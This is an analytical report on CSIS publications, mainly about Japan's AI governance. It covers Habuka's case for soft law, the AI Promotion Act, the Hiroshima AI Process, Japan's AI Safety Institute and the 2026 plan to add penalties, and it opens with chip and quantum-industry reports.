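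The two chip reports of 2026 are also about how a place can turn investment into a lasting industry. *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Shivakumar, Tomoshige and Bean, 2026) starts from India's strength in chip design and its many engineers. India is now expanding into manufacturing and packaging, and could make the world's concentrated supply chains less fragile. Poor infrastructure, complicated regulation and a shortage of suitable workers may slow this expansion. The government's India Semiconductor Mission is worth $9.1 billion, according to *Semiconductor Clusters in the Making*, an earlier CSIS article by Sujai Shivakumar and Shruti Sharma.

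The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas already has a large chip industry and leads the United States in chip exports. Tomoshige and Crane (2026), in *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level*, find that AI and national security have brought a wave of investment to the state. Further growth will depend on whether Texas can use that money to improve infrastructure and other critical areas.

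Making chips in America may cost too much. Mike Davis, an economist at Southern Methodist University, calls domestic manufacturing "incredibly expensive" in FOX 4's *Texas ramps up race for semiconductor chip production in the state* and says its value depends on geopolitics over the next 15 years. The India report contains a partial answer, since the United States could reduce its dependence on a few places without making everything at home. Diversification still costs money, though, and nobody can know in advance how much that insurance will be worth.

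Tomoshige's missing work on CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, would be relevant here because foreign companies help fund American chip factories. President Ford established CFIUS in 1975, and the Treasury Department chairs it. According to CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, Congress last overhauled the committee in 2018, extending its powers to some property deals and some investments that don't give the buyer control. There is no sign that Tomoshige wrote that article, and Tomoshige's position on reform is unknown.

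### What these works say about AI

The quantum pieces discuss AI mostly as a competitor for money. Tomoshige and Singerman put private investment in quantum technology in 2024 at $2.6 billion, or 2.4 percent of the $109 billion that American investors put into AI. The SBIR report, which they published two weeks later, says that AI received 109 times as much as quantum technology, which would leave quantum with only about $1 billion. They may have used a worldwide figure in one piece and an American one in the other, but AI received far more by either count.

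The January report also describes an experiment in which Chinese scientists used the Wukong quantum computer to fine-tune an AI model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). The model had over one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The scientists reported that their method needed 76 percent less computing than a common conventional one and made 15 percent fewer errors in learning. Tomoshige and Singerman call this a significant step, but say that others need to verify it and test it on larger and more varied tasks.

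In the September commentary, Tomoshige cites AI as a warning against planning too late. Spending by the 14 largest data centre companies will reach nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from less than $450 billion the year before, and power companies are struggling to keep up. Tomoshige adds that greater efficiency may not help, because cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. AI may also cause shortages for quantum companies, because some of their suppliers prefer to serve the faster-growing AI market.

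These pieces come closest to AI governance in a short passage on hype in the March commentary on government purchasing. In it, Tomoshige and Singerman write that hopes of artificial general intelligence within one or two years "have faded", and that the industry has begun to face the realities of energy costs, safety and feasibility. The first claim has held up poorly, given how fast AI advanced in the rest of 2026. They say nothing more about safety and propose no rules for AI developers.

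## Who at CSIS has written on Japan's AI governance, and what do they argue?

Hiroki Habuka is the main CSIS author on Japan's AI governance. In reports from 2023 to 2025, he argued that Japan should manage AI through existing laws and voluntary guidelines, which the government keeps revising, instead of one comprehensive statute. He wrote one of these reports, on the Hiroshima AI Process, with David U. Socol de la Osa. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Tagui Ichikawa describes the same policy but is more doubtful that the government has the expertise to carry it out.

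Japan's policy has since moved away from purely voluntary rules. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would place legal duties, backed by penalties, on providers of the most capable AI systems.

### Habuka's case for soft law

In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, which CSIS published in February 2023, Habuka divides AI regulation into regulation "on" AI, which manages its risks, and regulation "for" AI, which removes old rules that prevent people from using it. He counts non-binding guidelines as regulation.

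He argues for soft law because he thinks AI is too complex and changes too quickly for detailed legal rules, which could soon be out of date and discourage useful inventions. In his view, the government should publish guidance, let companies decide how to apply it, and revise it with companies, experts and the public. METI calls this agile governance. Binding laws still cover some uses. Firms that trade shares at high speed by algorithm, for example, must register with the government, manage their risks and keep records.

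Japan has changed many older laws as part of its regulation for AI. Gas plants normally shut down once a year for a safety inspection, but operators certified for advanced safety technology, including AI and drones, can run them for up to eight years without stopping. Habuka later supported a plan to let companies share personal data without consent for low-risk statistical work, including AI development. The Diet eased the privacy law in July 2026 and added safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

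Habuka helped design the policy he describes. His CSIS profile lists him as a lead author of METI's white papers on agile governance. He is therefore a good source on the government's intentions, but not a detached judge of the results. He does point out gaps in the law. Someone harmed by an AI system generally has to show that its developer or operator was negligent, which is difficult when nobody can explain the system's output. Japan's product liability law makes claims easier but covers only physical objects, so it may apply to a robot but not to the software inside it.

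### The change of course in 2024 and 2025

For part of 2024, Japan seemed to be heading for stricter AI rules. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka cites a February concept paper from the ruling LDP and a May white paper from the government's AI strategy team. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie many other products. The LDP's proposal would have required the models' developers to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities.

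Developments abroad were part of the reason. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"), written for an LDP working group, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024) compared rules in Europe, the United States and China before asking whether Japan needed its own. Ichikawa thinks the party worried less about harm in Japan than about being criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble elsewhere.

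The government's AI Policy Study Group took a lighter course in its interim report of 4 February 2025. It preferred existing laws for each sector and voluntary action by companies. It also proposed a law that would let the government gather information, but without sanctions for companies that refused. Habuka gives several reasons for the change:

- The risks of AI are complex, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well.
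- President Trump had repealed the Biden administration's order on AI.
- The LDP had lost its majority in October 2024, so an ambitious bill would have been hard to pass.

Habuka found the lighter approach reasonable because he thought AI mostly amplifies existing risks and creates few new ones. But he criticised the study group for meeting in private. He also wanted the government to do more to help start-ups, which often can't afford safety specialists, by explaining how existing laws apply to AI and how to test a system.

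Habuka's most useful warning was that the requests for information could leave honest companies worse off. This would happen if the government publicly criticised companies for what they disclosed, while those that refused to answer escaped scrutiny. He recommended using the answers to collect good practices and limiting who could see sensitive material. That would remove one reason to refuse, though companies with something to hide might still not answer.

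### The AI Promotion Act

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, the Cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, the lower house passed it on 24 April, and the upper house passed it on 28 May. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The remaining provisions, on the national AI plan and the body that drafts it, took effect on 1 September, as the Cabinet Office's page on the law confirms. Ichikawa's report gives the effective date as 28 May, which is a week too early.

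In *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS, October 2025), Habuka interprets the Act as a plan-do-check-act cycle, a method borrowed from management.

1. **Plan.** The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all other ministers join, drafts a national plan for the Cabinet to approve.
2. **Do.** The state supports research, shares computing facilities and data, trains people and issues guidelines. Companies, research institutions and citizens are supposed to help.
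3. **Check.** The government follows developments in AI, analyses cases in which its misuse has violated people's rights, and considers what to do about them.
4. **Act.** It uses the findings to advise companies and to revise its plan, guidelines or laws.

The third step rests on Article 16, which directs the government to collect information but gives it no power to compel anyone to provide it. Habuka describes the duties of companies and citizens as non-binding. The official English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) is a little stronger for companies, which "must cooperate" with government measures, while citizens need only endeavour to. The Act sets no penalty for either group. A company that breaks privacy, copyright or safety law can still be punished under that law.

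Habuka contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to follow set procedures for managing risk and keeping records. European authorities can take action against a provider that skips a procedure. In Japan, he says, enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred.

The Cabinet adopted Japan's first AI plan on 23 December 2025, four days after the headquarters issued guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. Both dates come from the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), a June draft of the second plan. The headquarters settled a draft of the second plan on 10 July.

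### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain in their 2024 CSIS report that the G7's framework has four parts. The first is an OECD study of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The second is a set of twelve guiding principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI. The third is a code of conduct that turns eleven of these principles, all but the one on responsible use, into more specific instructions for developers. The fourth consists of joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content.

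For instance, developers should look for risks by having people try to make their systems misbehave. They should also protect their systems against theft and tampering, and let outsiders report weaknesses. The Friends Group extends this work beyond the G7, mostly to other members of the OECD.

None of this is binding, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that it can still have practical effects. Companies can write the code into contracts, and courts might consider it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Governments can also borrow from it when they write laws, and if several do, a company can meet their requirements with much the same work. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call this interoperability and see it as the main benefit of the process.

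They also think that the code is too vague to be much practical use as it stands. Their main proposals are:

- a common definition of "advanced" AI, which might depend on computing power, training data or the kinds of material a system handles
- a list of typical risks, with a way of ranking systems by the harm they could do
- standard formats for companies' public reports and for sharing information about incidents
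- certification of high-risk systems and repeated audits
- cheaper and quicker remedies for victims, who might no longer have to prove what caused the damage
- limits on governments' own use of AI, and duties for companies that deploy systems made by others

The proposals on definitions and reports would make the code easier to apply while keeping it voluntary. Certification and remedies would be much harder to achieve, because somebody would need the authority to refuse a certificate or order compensation. The G7 has no such authority, so national laws would have to provide it.

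The OECD now runs a voluntary reporting system and publishes developers' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. This comes close to the standard report that Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted. Habuka suggested in October 2025 that Japan could also use these reports in its own inquiries under the AI Promotion Act. The Japanese government says in the June 2026 draft plan that it will develop and expand the Hiroshima AI Process and work through the Friends Group with countries in Southeast Asia and the Global South. The plan's section on governance doesn't mention the reporting system.

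### Ichikawa on culture and expertise

Ichikawa puts more weight on culture, arguing that people in Japan worry less than people in the West that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. As a result, there is little demand for strict rules before harm occurs. Ichikawa adds that soft law suits the relationship between Japanese companies and the state, since most companies follow official guidance even when they don't have to.

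The first claim needs some qualification, because the Cabinet Office's page on the AI Promotion Act lists public anxiety about AI's risks as part of the law's background. People may worry about fraud or privacy without fearing extinction, but these worries could also lead them to support stricter rules.

Ichikawa argues that soft law reduces accidental harm, mainly at large companies, but acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms and that criminals will ignore them.

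Ichikawa's greatest concern is the shortage of AI expertise in government. Only METI and the communications ministry know much about AI, and even their knowledge is limited. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the policy, relies on officials who come from those ministries for short periods. Specialists are hard to bring in because civil servants usually stay for life. The shortage is especially serious for agile governance, because officials have to revise rules often and need to understand what has changed. Ichikawa recommends a recruitment and training plan for the whole government.

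On foreign policy, Ichikawa argues that Japan promotes interoperability because it cannot set standards through market power like the United States or lead global standard-setting like the European Union. In Ichikawa's view, Japan can instead mediate between them and should agree with Washington on a common view of AI governance. The Japanese government supported the report financially, which is relevant when weighing its favourable view of Japan's diplomatic role.

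### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The institute evaluates AI models, helps write safety guidelines and works on international standards with its foreign counterparts.

Habuka explains why evaluation matters even for ordinary uses of AI. By May 2025, Japan had revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that required old-fashioned methods, such as inspection by a person. Companies may now use AI for many of these tasks, but the rules don't specify how good the AI must be or who is liable if it fails. In a July 2025 paper, the institute set a goal of developing ways to check whether AI systems meet a standard and whether their data is good enough. It planned to focus on healthcare and robotics.

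The government has since given the institute a larger task. Under the June 2026 draft plan, it will evaluate highly capable models for threats to national security and assess their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It will also collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from abroad. The plan calls for more technical staff and better testing facilities. On 10 July, Prime Minister Takaichi said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the institute so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This suggests that the capacity to do so was still inadequate.

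The institute's legal position is also weak. The AI Promotion Act doesn't mention it or give it a right to examine models. The institute can test models that are open to the public, but it needs a developer's cooperation to study one before release.

### The plan to add penalties

A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act on 28 October 2026 and produced an outline of its conclusions on 18 November. The fullest account is in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) ("Outline for revising the AI law limits penalties to failure to report or obey orders, and covers foreign companies"). Under the outline, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's questions. The government could recommend measures and then order them. The AI Safety Institute would have a larger role, though the outline doesn't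 define that role.

The state could punish a company for refusing to report or disobeying an order, but not simply for having poor safety measures. The duties would apply only to AI capable of playing a central part in grave harm, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with biological or nuclear material. They would also cover foreign services if enough people in Japan used them. A company that merely builds another firm's model into its product would probably not have the same duties. The working group had not yet decided how capable a model must be for the duties to apply or how large the penalties should be.

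A government panel outlined a draft bill along these lines on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Until the Diet passes the bill, the AI Promotion Act will have no penalties.

Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. It also asked that reports to the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty to report. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model.

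### Are voluntary rules regulation at all?

Habuka argues that AI in Japan is already subject to binding laws on privacy, copyright, finance and safety, and that the voluntary guidelines only supplement them. This is his main reply to critics who say that voluntary rules are not regulation. He adds that a company with many customers needs to manage its risks well or the public will reject its services. Some Japanese companies have abandoned AI projects because of public criticism, even though the projects were not necessarily illegal.

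Kyoko Yoshinaga makes a related argument in a paper for the National Bureau of Asian Research, another American institute. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) describes the system as a mixture of soft and hard law that works well in Japan's legal and cultural setting, and on this view the critics consider only half of it.

These replies are convincing for familiar harms, such as a leak of personal data, where a law already exists and a court can award damages. They are weaker for a model that could help someone carry out a devastating attack. Penalties would come too late, and the company might never be able to pay for the damage. Public criticism is also little help when outsiders can't see how a company tests its models.

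The best evidence against relying on goodwill is that some companies did not cooperate when officials investigated under Article 16, according to the working group's outline. The outline doesn't name them or give their reasons. But Ichikawa's argument that companies follow official guidance out of custom applies mainly to Japanese firms, and many of the most advanced models come from American ones.

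The revision does less to weaken Habuka's case for agile governance. The Act requires the government to review the law and change it if necessary, and the working group is doing that. The group would also keep existing laws and guidelines for most AI, as Habuka recommended. But at least for the most capable systems, it rejects his early 2025 view that AI mainly amplifies old risks, because it wants new duties for dangers that existing laws can't handle.

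Agile governance also has to be fast enough to keep up with threats. The working group produced an outline only three weeks after its first meeting, but the Diet has yet to vote, and cyberattacks that use AI are already increasing.
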